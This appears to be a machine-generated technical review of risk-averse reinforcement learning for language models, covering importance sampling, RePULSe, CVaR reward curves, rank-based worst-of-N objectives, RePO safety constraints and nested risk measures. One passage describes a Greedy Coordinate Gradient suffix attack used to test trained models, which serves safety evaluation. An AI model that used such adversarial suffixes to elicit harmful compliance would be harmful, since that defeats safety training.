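Importance sampling provides one. Instead of sampling from the policy π, a program samples from a proposal model q that produces the rare event more often, then multiplies each result by π(y|x)/q(y|x). For any quantity f,

average of f(y) under π = average of f(y) × π(y|x)/q(y|x) under q.

Suppose the policy gives a harmful response once in 100,000 draws and the proposal model gives one once in ten. Each harmful draw from the proposal then gets a weight of 1/10,000. A batch of 64 draws from the proposal contains about six harmful responses and gives an estimate of the policy's harm probability with a standard error of about 38% of its value. Direct sampling would need about 710,000 draws for the same precision.

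Angell and colleagues use this method to count rare harms in finished models. For training, Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction α cuts the variance of the CVaR gradient to at most α times its former value if the threshold is accurate. At α = 1%, the variance falls at least a hundredfold. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) presents a method that learns where to sample during optimisation, since the location of the tail depends on the solution.

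A proposal model also has to produce the same kinds of harm as the policy. If it almost never produces one of them, most batches will contain no examples of it, and the estimates from those batches will be too low without any sign of a problem.

### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues built a proposal model into the training of a language model. Their method, RePULSe, aims its samples at the distribution

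σ(y|x) proportional to π(y|x) × e^(−b × r(x, y)),

where b sets how strongly it favours low rewards. This is the distribution that the imagined opponent chooses in the exponential criterion. It gives weight to responses that are both bad and reasonably likely under the current policy, so it moves as the policy improves. Each training step works as follows:

1. The proposal model, which can start as a copy of the policy, writes several responses to each prompt.
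2. The program weights each response by π(y|x) × e^(−b × r)/q(y|x), and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
3. The program trains the proposal model to match σ, using a loss that heavily penalises missing any part of it. This encourages the proposal model to find many kinds of bad response.
4. The policy writes its own responses, and an ordinary policy gradient raises their average reward. A second loss lowers the log-probability of the proposal model's responses, in proportion to their weights.

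Zhao and colleagues first tried an ordinary policy gradient for the second loss as well, with the average reward of the bad samples as the baseline. This made the least bad of them more likely, and the policy soon learned to give low-reward responses. Lowering the probability of all the bad samples worked better.

RePULSe is closely related to a concave curve. If the policy served as its own proposal model and sampling were perfect, the two losses together would equal an ordinary policy gradient with the reward

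u(r) = r − (m/A(x)) × e^(−b × r).

The weight on the second loss is m, and A(x) is the average of e^(−b × r) over the policy's responses to the prompt. For a given A(x), this is an increasing concave curve. The second loss is also m × b times the gradient of the exponential criterion J_b, which is a risk measure over all the responses. The same average update can therefore come from a curve or a risk measure. The learned proposal model changes only which responses the program uses to estimate that update.

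This makes RePULSe a good test of the sampling argument. Zhao and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on a curved reward, r − m × e^(−b × r), which leaves out A(x). They also ran RePULSe without its learned proposal model, reweighting the policy's own samples instead. The second comparison matters because A(x) falls as the policy improves, so RePULSe's implied curve keeps getting steeper while the simple curve stays fixed.

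### A test with exact probabilities

The first experiment was small enough for Zhao and colleagues to calculate the probability of bad outputs exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. To find the total probability, they evaluated the second token for each of about 50,000 possible first tokens.

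PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, both lowered the probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended with a far lower probability, at almost the same average reward. There was no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective stopped the probability from going to zero. PPO and REINFORCE failed to reach that target, and the simplified formula predicts their slowdown.

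Without the penalty, the policies also degenerated into outputs such as "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a second version with β = 10, which produced outputs such as "world leader" and "college professor". In this version, RePULSe reached a lower probability of bad outputs than the curved reward did at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty). With β = 0.1 and β = 1, the results were essentially the same as with no penalty.

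### Curved rewards against a learned proposal

The next experiments used ordinary chat models and 20,000 training prompts, some harmless and some adversarial. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a cut-off. They read samples to choose the cut-off so that most outputs below it were egregious.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
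| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Approximate reward range | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Cut-off for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

RePULSe needs samples from two models, so Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe's policy therefore got half as many updates as the policies trained with the other methods.

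They plotted average return against the share of bad outputs on new prompts, then drew a line for each method through the settings that none of its other settings beat on both measures. Once training is close to its target, reducing bad outputs further must lower average return, because the policy with the highest average return still has some probability of producing them. On both models, RePULSe offered a better trade-off at low rates of bad outputs than the plain rewards, the curved rewards, or the version without a learned proposal model. The ranking was the same when they measured CVaR instead.

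The curved rewards in this comparison were steep. The best settings had m from 0.3 to 3 and b from 0.3 to 1. With m = 1 and b = 1, a reward of 5 stays at about 5, a reward of zero becomes −1, and a reward of −5 becomes −153. Zhao and colleagues tried values of b up to 10, but at b = 3 a reward of −5 would become about −3 million. In RePULSe, values of b between 5 and 30 generally worked best, with smaller values for the larger model because its rewards covered a wider range. RePULSe can use such values because its weights add up to one, so a larger b shifts weight between samples without making the update extremely large.

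This is the most direct evidence that sampling limits how much a concave reward can help. The version without a learned proposal model did worse than the version with one, even though both used the same second loss and the same rescaled weights. But the experiment doesn't show that concave rewards are useless, since all the methods started from models with some safety training, and the concave rewards were compared with a method designed to outperform them.

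The bad outputs were also not very rare. To make the CVaR results comparable, Zhao and colleagues looked at the worst 0.01% of responses from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger one. The rewards for these responses were similar to those for outputs below the cut-offs, which suggests that bad outputs occurred at rates of around one in 10,000 and three in 1,000. At the first rate, a test of 50,000 responses contains about five bad outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about harms that occur once in a million responses.

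Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt so that the model complies. They used ten harmful prompts, sampled 1,000 responses to each modified prompt, and counted the attack as successful if any response fell below the cut-off. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, though ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

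### Generalisation, convergence and scale

The main reason to doubt the sampling argument is that a neural network doesn't learn about each response separately. A model could phrase the same poison recipe in a million ways, each with a tiny probability. Training that makes one version less likely will probably affect the others, and may affect answers to similar prompts. In a run with 20,000 prompts and 20 draws for each, a harmful output with a probability of one in 100,000 on every prompt would appear about four times, and those four examples might be enough to reduce its probability on every prompt.

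A side experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. Instead of using a smooth curve, they subtracted a fixed penalty from every reward below a threshold. On the smaller model, a threshold of −3 reduced outputs with rewards below −5 more than a threshold of −5 did. They suspect this is because moderately bad responses are more common, so the model has more examples to learn from, and what it learns seems to generalise to worse responses.

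How far generalisation reduces a rare harm depends on whether the harm resembles a common fault. A rude answer resembles many milder ones, but a single dangerous error in an otherwise excellent medical answer may resemble no common fault. Generalisation can even increase harm, if rewarding detailed medical answers makes dangerous details more likely. In the DistilGPT2 test, generalisation wasn't enough to remove the bad outputs, but a task with one prompt and two tokens gives a model little to generalise from.

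RePULSe's advantage also depends on ordinary training being nearly finished. In the main experiments, doubling the number of passes from two to four improved the other methods only modestly, so RePULSe lost little by making half as many policy updates. With weaker KL penalties, training takes longer to converge. RePULSe could still beat the other methods there when they also made two passes, but it was far behind when they made four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to win eventually in those conditions, but they lacked the computing power to check. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power may do better to use it on ordinary training first.

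The proposal model is harder to train for frontier models. If it starts as a copy of a policy that almost never gives harmful responses, its first samples will contain none. The factor e^(−b × r) still gives the most weight to the lowest-reward responses it finds, so it can move towards harmful ones step by step if responses with progressively lower rewards lead there. Zhao and colleagues found this more effective than targeting only responses below a cut-off, which gives no signal until one appears. They acknowledge that a model with very few bad outputs may still provide too little signal, and that a capable proposal model would be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it.

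Newer methods for estimating rare events find bad outputs in other ways. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's own parameters to make the event more likely, guided by a substitute score that gives a signal even when the event hasn't occurred. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model and spends more of its budget continuing the partial responses that look most likely to lead to the event. Both methods measure rare outputs without training against them, but a developer could use the responses they find in RePULSe's second loss, which accepts samples from any source as long as the program can calculate their weights.

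## Whether a fixed curve can reproduce a risk-averse policy

With a KL penalty, some concave curve applied to each response's reward always leads to the same best policy as CVaR. But the curve has to bend at a reward that varies from prompt to prompt. If it bends in the wrong place, training can fail to reduce the harm or can remove nearly every response except the highest-scoring one.

### When the choice makes no difference

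Suppose the reward has no noise, training has no KL penalty, and the policy can be any distribution over responses. Every strictly increasing curve then leads to a policy that always gives a top-scoring response. Maximizing CVaR at any level does too, because any lower-scoring response would fall in the worst fraction α and pull CVaR below the highest reward. But value at risk at α = 5% does not distinguish a policy that always gives a top-scoring response from one that does so 96% of the time and explains how to make a nerve agent the other 4%.

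In ordinary reinforcement learning, some of the randomness usually comes from the environment. In the maze that Greenberg and colleagues used, the guard appears at random, so the agent has to choose between lotteries. When a language model answers a fixed prompt, the randomness comes from its own sampling. A noise-free reward model gives each finished response one score, so the policy can remove all the risk by always giving the same response.

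Tasks with many steps also limit what a curve can do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that rewards for individual steps cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utilities of the total reward. If two steps receive rewards of 1 and 3, a utility function u gives the total a utility of u(4), which generally differs from u(1) + u(3). This problem does not arise when a reward model scores a whole response once, because the developer can apply the curve to that score.

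Curves and risk measures can therefore lead to different policies only when one of the simplifying assumptions fails. A KL penalty keeps the policy spread over many responses. A network's shared parameters may tie good responses to bad ones, as in the example of policies P and Q. Noise in the reward makes even a single response's score uncertain. If nine graders in ten give a response 3 and the tenth gives it −4, its average is 2.3, which is higher than that of a response that always gets 2. The Inada curve and CVaR at α = 10% both rank the constant 2 higher. Training may also stop before it reaches its target.

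### CVaR as a curve with one bend

With a KL penalty, the risk-averse objective for one prompt is

CVaR_α(r) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses CVaR as the highest value, over all thresholds η, of the average of

u_η(r) = η − (η − r)₊/α.

This curve has slope 1/α below η and is flat above it. We can fix η at the threshold that gives the CVaR of the policy that maximises the objective, then use u_η as an ordinary reward. That policy's average u_η equals its CVaR. Every other policy's average is at most its own CVaR, because CVaR uses the best threshold for each policy. Fixing the threshold can therefore lower the scores of other policies but not the score of the best one, which still comes first.

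If the policy can take any form, the closed-form solution gives

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(−(η − r(x, y))₊/(αβ)) / Z(x).

*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for models that turn random noise into images or molecules. It also shows that the best η is the value at risk of the finished policy, not of the reference policy.

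The argument about fixing the threshold also works when a network can represent only some policies. Suppose policy Q always gets a reward of 2, while policy P usually gets 3 but gets −5 once in 1,000 samples. CVaR at α = 0.1% ranks Q above P. A curve with slope 1,000 below 2 and slope zero above it gives P an average of −5 and Q an average of 2, so it also ranks Q above P. CVaR violates the independence axiom, so no single curve ranks all policies as CVaR does, but a curve only needs to rank the same policy highest.

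In the three-response example, with α = 0.1 and β = 1, the best threshold is 0. The harmful response lies 4 points below it, so its probability falls by a factor of about e⁴⁰, from 1% to about 4 in 10²⁰. The ordinary and excellent responses lie on the flat part of the curve, so they keep the same ratio to each other as in the reference policy, with probabilities of 89.9% and 10.1%. The KL divergence is 0.01, the smallest possible for a policy that never gives the harmful response.

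The factor of e⁴⁰ would be the same if the reference policy gave the harmful response once in a million samples. This differs from the comparison of P and Q, in which a one-in-a-million harm had little effect at α = 10%, because a developer there could avoid the harm only by giving up the policy's good responses. Here the policy can drop the harmful response alone, and the KL penalty for doing so shrinks with that response's probability. The common responses also determine the threshold, so a developer can find it without sampling the harm, though training still has to sample the harm, or something similar, to reach the target.

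A drawback of the flat top is that the objective doesn't reward an excellent response more than an ordinary one. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, combine CVaR with the average reward and prove a similar equivalence. If each gets half the weight and α = 0.1, the curve has slope 5.5 below η and 0.5 above it. For the three responses, η is still 0, but the excellent response's probability rises to 23%. The harmful response's probability is about 2 in 10¹², and the KL is 0.08. This curve looks much like the Inada curve with a steeper bottom, so a curve chosen by hand can come close to one derived from a risk measure.

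The same reasoning covers a wider family of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents, which *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) uses to control the losses of prediction systems. For rewards, each member of the family is the highest value over η of

η + (average of φ(r − η)),

where φ is a concave curve. CVaR uses a φ with one bend, and the exponential criterion uses φ(t) = (1 − e^(−at))/a. In the exponential case, changing η only changes the multiplier on e^(−ar). The factor 1/A(x) in RePULSe's implied curve is a multiplier of this kind.

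### A bend in the wrong place

The table shows what happens in the three-response example when the developer trains on u_η with different thresholds. The last column gives the value of the risk-averse objective for each resulting policy.

| Threshold η | Harmful | Ordinary | Excellent | KL from reference | CVaR − β × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1% | 89% | 10% | 0 | −0.40 |
| −3 | 0.00005% | 89.9% | 10.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
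| 0 | 4 in 10²⁰ | 89.9% | 10.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 31% | 69% | 1.01 | −1.01 |
| 2 | 1 in 10²⁷ | 2 in 10⁸ | almost 100% | 2.30 | −0.30 |

At η = −6, every response lies on the flat part of the curve, so training changes nothing. At η = 2, no response lies above the bend, and the curve is the raw reward multiplied by ten, minus a constant. This has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.1, and the policy gives the excellent response almost every time. Between these extremes, setting the threshold too low does little damage as long as it stays well above the harmful reward, but setting it even slightly too high moves the policy a long way from the reference.

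A single threshold for all prompts can make both mistakes at once. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so the same three responses could score −10, −6 and −4 on one prompt and 1, 5 and 7 on another. With η = 0, the curve multiplies the raw reward by ten on the first prompt and does nothing on the second. Measuring rewards relative to a reference response, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues do, removes such shifts.

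Even with centred rewards, the best threshold η still depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. In the three-response example, the best η stays at 0 until β falls to about 0.87, then jumps to 2. Below that point, raising the worst tenth of responses from a reward of 0 to 2 is worth the extra divergence from the reference policy. A curve that works well at one value of β may therefore be wrong at another, even on the same prompt.

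### Finding the threshold before training

Liu and colleagues learn the threshold with a small network while the policy trains. Wang, De Santi and colleagues find it first, using only samples from the reference policy. For each candidate η, they calculate

η + β × log(average over π_ref of exp(−(η − r)₊/(αβ))).

This is the best objective value any policy can reach with that threshold. They choose the η that maximises it, then run ordinary fine-tuning once on the resulting curve.

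They compared this method with an earlier one that resets the threshold to the current policy's value at risk after each round of training. In a small two-dimensional example, the earlier method's policy swung back and forth because each change in the policy moved the threshold. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to score well on a model of human preferences, giving each method 82 hours of GPU time. The worst 20% of images had an average score of −0.31 with the threshold fixed in advance, −0.37 with ordinary fine-tuning, and −0.60 with the repeatedly reset threshold. Average scores over all images were 0.85, 0.85 and 0.63, in the same order. Fixing the threshold improved the tail score over ordinary fine-tuning by about 0.06, roughly twice the reported uncertainty of 0.03 in each tail score.

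Their February 2026 preprint states that the value being maximized over η always has a single peak, so any uphill search will find the best threshold. The proof has a sign error for the low-reward tail, and the three-response example is a counterexample. With β = 1, the value peaks at −0.01 when η = 0 and at −0.30 when η = 2, and it falls to −1.76 between them. An uphill search that starts at η = 1 ends at η = 2 and gives a policy that almost always produces the excellent response. Liang and Yu prove that this can happen whenever the rewards have a gap in the middle.

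To guarantee a single peak, they add a quadratic penalty that pulls η towards a chosen centre. At α = 0.1 and β = 1, their general guarantee needs a penalty coefficient above 25, which is so large that the choice of centre mostly determines the answer. In their synthetic test, the guarantee would need a coefficient above 6.25, but they used 0.02 and found nearly the same tail performance for any value from 0 to 0.2. A simpler solution is to calculate the search function at each sampled reward and pick the reward where it is highest. This works because the function, when estimated from a finite sample, curves upwards between neighbouring sampled rewards, so its highest point is always at one of them.

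The threshold has to be more accurate when α is smaller. A bound in Liang and Yu's analysis implies that an error of δ in the threshold changes the probability of any set of responses by at most δ/(4αβ). With β = 1 and α = 10%, an error of 0.04 can shift at most 10 percentage points of probability. The same guarantee at α = 0.1% requires an error of at most 0.0004.

### A KL penalty inside the risk measure

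This equivalence applies when the KL penalty is outside CVaR. Liu and colleagues put it inside. They apply CVaR to the regularised reward of each response,

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

so a response gets a bonus if the policy has made it rarer than it was under the reference policy. Chaudhary and colleagues do much the same by including a penalty for each token in the return to which they apply CVaR.

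Under the ordinary RLHF policy, the regularised reward G is the same for every response to a given prompt. The closed-form solution gives log(π/π_ref) = r/β − log Z(x), and substituting this into G cancels the reward and leaves β log Z(x). In the three-response example with β = 1, the ordinary RLHF policy makes the harmful response about 89 times rarer than the reference policy does. This earns the response a bonus of 4.49, which raises its regularised reward from −4 to 0.49, the same value as for the ordinary and excellent responses.

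Under the ordinary RLHF policy, G has only one value, so its CVaR is the same at every α. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the average and the ordinary RLHF policy has the highest possible average of G. With an unrestricted policy and perfect training, the objective in Liu and colleagues would therefore have the same solution at every risk level. The harmful response would keep a probability of 0.011%, compared with 4 in 10²⁰ when the penalty is outside CVaR at α = 0.1.

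Yet their models became much less harmless when they raised α. The ideal policy under this objective does not depend on α, so the difference must come from the limits of the network, unfinished training or approximations in the algorithm. The effect can still be useful, since real networks are limited and real training stops early. It is evidence that risk-averse training finds a better policy in practice, but it does not show that the ideal policy under the risk-averse objective is safer.

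### The worst of several samples

CVaR is only one way to consider several responses together. Balashankar and colleagues proved that a per-response reward can handle the worst of N samples, and their proof covers any inference-time procedure, meaning any rule that turns the policy's distribution into the distribution of responses users receive. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes such procedures the same way.

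The proof is short. Balashankar and colleagues take the best policy π⋆ for the chosen objective and define the new reward as

R(x, y) = β × log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Putting R into the closed-form solution returns π⋆. This works for any policy that gives only responses the reference policy could have given, however the developer chose it. The result therefore gives little support to concave curves. It shows that a suitable score exists for each response, but calculating it requires already knowing the best policy. The proof does not show that the score is a function of the original reward, let alone a concave one.

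A second theorem shows that a response's score equals the rate at which the win rate rises when the best policy gives that response slightly more probability. The scores therefore depend on the best policy, which itself depends on the scores through the closed-form solution. A developer could alternate between updating the two, but Balashankar and colleagues consider this impractical for real language models and do not know whether it would reach the best policy.

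They avoid this problem by replacing each reward with its rank q, the share of reference responses that score lower. If no two responses tie, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, whatever the prompt or reward model. They can therefore find the curve once, for an imaginary model whose responses are numbers between 0 and 1, and use it on every prompt.

For the worst of N samples, the slope of the best curve at rank q is

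N² × (1 − q)^(N−1) × (1 − F(q))^(N−1),

where F(q) is the share of the trained policy's responses with a rank of at most q. With N = 1, the slope is 1 everywhere and the curve is a straight line. With N = 2 or more, both factors in parentheses shrink as q rises, so the curve is concave in the rank. For N = 4, the slope falls from 16 at the bottom to zero at the top. If the policy is still the same as the reference, the slope is about 8.5 at the tenth percentile and 0.25 at the median. As the policy improves, F(q) falls and the curve becomes steeper at the higher ranks, much as the CVaR threshold rises with the policy.

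A fixed curve can reproduce this risk-averse objective on every prompt once the developer has chosen N and β. The exponential curves described earlier closely approximate it.

### Ranks and severity

A curve that is concave in the rank need not be concave in the reward. Ranks change very little over parts of the reward scale that the reference policy rarely reaches, and severe harms lie in those parts. Suppose the reference policy gives a rude reply with a reward of −4 in 1% of samples, and a lethal answer with a reward of −40 once in a million samples. Counting ties as half, their ranks are about 0.005 and 0.0000005, and an ordinary reply has a rank of about 0.455. The exponential curve for N = 4, −e^(−10q), gives −0.95 for the rude reply, −1.00 for the lethal answer and −0.01 for the ordinary reply.

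The transformed reward therefore falls by 0.94 from an ordinary reply to a rude one, but by only 0.05 from a rude reply to a lethal answer. As a function of the original reward, the curve is steep over the first 4 points below an ordinary reply and almost flat over the next 36. This shape is closer to the plain sigmoid than to the Inada curve. More samples cannot correct the shape, because even perfectly measured ranks contain no information about how much worse one response is than another.

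The harmlessness experiment confirmed that the method transfers from the imaginary model to a real one, but it provides little evidence about severe harms. The curve calculated to be best for the worst of four samples also worked best when Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM 2. They measured the improvement in worst-of-N win rate with a larger reward model, which agrees with human preferences on about 77% of harmlessness comparisons. On average, the worst of four samples falls at about the 20th percentile of the policy's distribution, so the objective mostly concerns common failures. Reaching one-in-a-million harms this way would require N in the millions.

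Using ranks also solves the threshold problem for CVaR. Ranks are evenly spread, which meets a condition under which Liang and Yu prove that the objective has only one peak as the threshold η varies. The best threshold is then the same for every prompt. At α = 10%, it is 0.21 for β = 1 and about 0.955 for β = 0.05. A single curve that bends at that rank gives the best policy for the CVaR of the ranks, although it too doesn't account for severity.

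Keeping the raw rewards preserves severity but requires a separate threshold for each prompt. Estimating that threshold need not take more sampling than ranking does, because Balashankar and colleagues already draw 100 reference responses per prompt to estimate ranks, and the rewards of those responses can be used for the threshold too. The estimate will be rough if β is small, because the best threshold then lies among the highest rewards, where the sample has few responses.

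## Risk over tokens, over responses and over prompts

When each prompt has its own threshold η, training works on the worst responses to every prompt, even when those responses are harmless, whereas a shared threshold concentrates training on the prompts that produce bad responses. Other methods apply a risk measure at every token. Researchers call all of these methods risk-averse, but the methods protect against different failures.

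### Dangerous prompts and unlucky samples

Suppose a harmful response scores 0 and any other response scores 1, and two policies each give a harmful response once in 10,000 samples overall. The concentrated policy gives harmful responses to only one prompt in 1,000, but in 10% of its samples on that prompt. The even policy gives one once in 10,000 samples on every prompt. The table shows four ways to score the policies, with α = 0.1%.

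| Measure | Concentrated policy | Even policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| CVaR over each prompt's responses, averaged over prompts | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| CVaR over prompts, using each prompt's average reward | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| CVaR over the responses to all prompts together | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues train on the average of the per-prompt CVaRs. Under the concentrated policy, the worst 0.1% of responses to the dangerous prompt are all harmful, so that prompt's CVaR is zero. But the prompt makes up only a thousandth of the average, so the objective is still 0.999. The objective is risk-averse over the responses to each prompt but risk-neutral across prompts. It would stay at 0.999 if the dangerous prompt's harm rate rose from 10% to 100%, because that prompt's CVaR is already at its minimum.

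Liu and colleagues attribute the same objective to Risk-Averse RLHF. However, Chaudhary and colleagues' formula takes the worst fraction α of all responses, regardless of prompt, and their program picks the lowest returns from a batch with one response per prompt. This is the measure in the table's last row. It responds to both kinds of harm, but Bradley-Terry rewards have no common zero across prompts, so the worst tenth of the combined responses may all come from one prompt whose responses score low, even if another prompt's responses include a poison recipe.

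Chaudhary and colleagues report results for a tail of prompts, which they selected by the sentiment or toxicity of the prompts' own text. A friendly prompt would therefore not be in the tail, even if the trained model regularly continued it with nasty text.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) measures the prompt tail by computing a win rate for each prompt and averaging the worst 12.5% or 25% of prompts. It repeats this for random prompts, for mildly and severely unsafe ones, and for prompts where safety conflicts with the preference label. A model could still give a harmful response once in 10,000 samples on every prompt without visibly changing any of these win rates.

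If a policy could treat each prompt separately, maximizing every prompt's objective would maximize both the average and the CVaR of those objectives over prompts. The choice between the two matters because one network answers all the prompts, so an update that improves responses to common prompts can worsen responses to a rare one. A limit on average cost also links prompts, because low costs on some allow high costs on others.

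### Constraints that prompts cannot trade

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this effect safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, costs of −10 and 5 on two prompts average below the limit of zero, even though the positive cost means the second response is unsafe. Costs are easier to compare across prompts than ordinary rewards because annotators also label each response as safe or unsafe, and these labels fix the zero point.

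Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the unsafe part of the cost. It maximises

average of [R(x, y) − λ × max(C(x, y), 0)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the helpfulness reward, C is the cost and λ is the strength of the penalty. After each batch, the program raises λ in proportion to the average violation, up to a maximum. It trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone, so the policy gains nothing by making a safe response look even safer. For unsafe responses, it combines helpfulness and cost.

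Peng and colleagues present RePO as a constraint on every prompt, but its penalty depends on one response at a time, and the objective averages it over prompts and responses. As a function of harmlessness (the negative of the cost), the penalty term is a concave curve with slope λ below zero and slope zero above it. The CVaR curve has the same shape when its threshold is fixed at zero, so RePO is a form of per-response shaping. The curve prevents safe responses from offsetting harmful ones without any measure of risk across responses.

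However, no finite λ meets the strict constraint, because the closed-form solution makes unsafe responses rarer but never eliminates them. Because λ grows only when a batch contains an unsafe response, very rare harms hardly raise it.

The best evidence for safety compensation comes from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. The table gives the main results. SACPO applies direct preference optimization (DPO) to helpfulness and safety one after the other.

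| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
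| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama's average cost well below zero, but 23% of the model's responses were still unsafe. The Llama rows are the fairer comparison, because in the Alpaca rows, Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other teams had already published. RePO also slightly raised the helpfulness reward on both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. GPT-4's figures are lower partly because it judged mostly different prompts.

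With one response per prompt, the test can't show whether RePO's remaining failures lie in the prompt tail or the response tail.

### Risk measures at every token

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so a developer could also apply risk aversion at each token. A nested risk measure does this by working backwards from the end of the response. At each point, it combines the values of the possible next tokens into one number, giving extra weight to the low values, and this number becomes the value of that point. The measures in earlier sections apply only once, to the finished responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call those measures static and nested ones dynamic.

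Suppose the first token leads to a safe branch 90% of the time and to a risky branch 10% of the time, and half the responses in the risky branch are harmful. Harmful responses again score 0 and all others score 1. At α = 10%, the worst tenth of finished responses is the risky branch, and half of it is harmful, so the CVaR of the whole response is 0.5. The nested version first takes the worst tenth within the risky branch, which is all harmful, so that branch has a value of 0. The risky branch is also the worst tenth of first tokens, so the nested CVaR is 0.

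Nested CVaR at α = 10% averages over the worst tenth of outcomes at each token, so after two tokens it counts only the worst tenth of the worst tenth. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) warns that this compounds the risk of bad outcomes at every step. Suppose a harmful response has reward 0, all others have reward 1, and the harmful one requires five successive tokens that each have a probability of 10%. The policy produces it about once in 100,000 samples. The nested CVaR is then 0, while the CVaR of the whole response is 0.9999.

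Nested CVaR does not reliably account for very rare harms without a tiny α. If a single token with a probability of one in 100,000 leads to the same harm, the nested CVaR is also 0.9999. The weight on a harm therefore depends on how its improbability is divided among the tokens, which is unrelated to its severity.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that nested CVaR can be too optimistic as well as too conservative. Suppose the first token leads, with equal probability, to a branch that always scores 0.5 or to one that scores 0 in 5% of cases and 1 otherwise. At α = 10%, both branches have a CVaR of 0.5, so the nested value is 0.5. But the worst 10% of responses consists of the 2.5% of all responses that score 0 and another 7.5% that score 0.5, so the CVaR of the whole response is 0.375.

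### Time consistency

The main argument for nested measures is that they are time-consistent. If a plan is best at the start, the rest of it is still best later under the same criterion.

Whole-response CVaR lacks this property. In the example with the risky branch, suppose the model could also end that branch with a dull reply that always scores 0.3. At the start, with α = 10%, a policy that gambles on the 50% chance of harm has a CVaR of 0.5 and one that gives the dull reply has a CVaR of 0.3, so CVaR favours the gamble. Once the model is in the risky branch, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 and the dull reply still has 0.3, so the ranking reverses although nothing unexpected has happened. Nested CVaR favours the dull reply at both points and so gives the safer policy here, although whole-response CVaR would also favour the dull reply at the start if α were 5%.

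With rewards along the way, the best decision for whole-response CVaR can also depend on what has happened so far. An agent with 6 points and a threshold of 5 loses nothing by gambling for 0 or 4 more points, but an agent with 3 points might end up below the threshold. Lim and Malik describe the solution that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed in 2011:

1. Choose a threshold η and add it to the agent's description of its situation.
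2. Subtract each reward from the threshold as it arrives (and adjust for discounting, if later rewards count for less).
3. Find the policy with the smallest average shortfall at the end.
4. Reset η to the value at risk of that policy's total reward, and repeat.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that a method with this kind of extended state can come as close as desired to the best CVaR, if it also searches over a grid of starting thresholds.

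Language models need much less of this machinery. When the reward arrives only at the end and there is no discounting, nothing is subtracted from η along the way, so it stays constant throughout the response. The model conditions on the whole prompt and everything it has written, so its policy can already depend on the full history. A KL penalty on each token is an intermediate reward, but it is also determined by the text so far.

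Whole-response CVaR can also guide individual tokens. For a fixed η, let u_η be the CVaR curve with its bend at η. The value of an unfinished response s is

V(s) = β × log(average of exp(u_η(r)/β) over the reference policy's completions of s).

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(V/β), where V is the value of the text up to and including that token, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Liang and Yu prove the corresponding result for diffusion models, which also build an output in steps.

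### Learning the distribution of returns

A program needs the distribution of possible returns to apply a risk measure partway through a task, but most reinforcement learning methods predict only the average. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos showed how to learn this distribution with C51, a method that represents the range of returns with 51 fixed values and predicts a probability for each. After an action, the program takes the distribution it predicts for the next state, discounts the returns, adds the reward just observed, and moves its earlier prediction towards the result.

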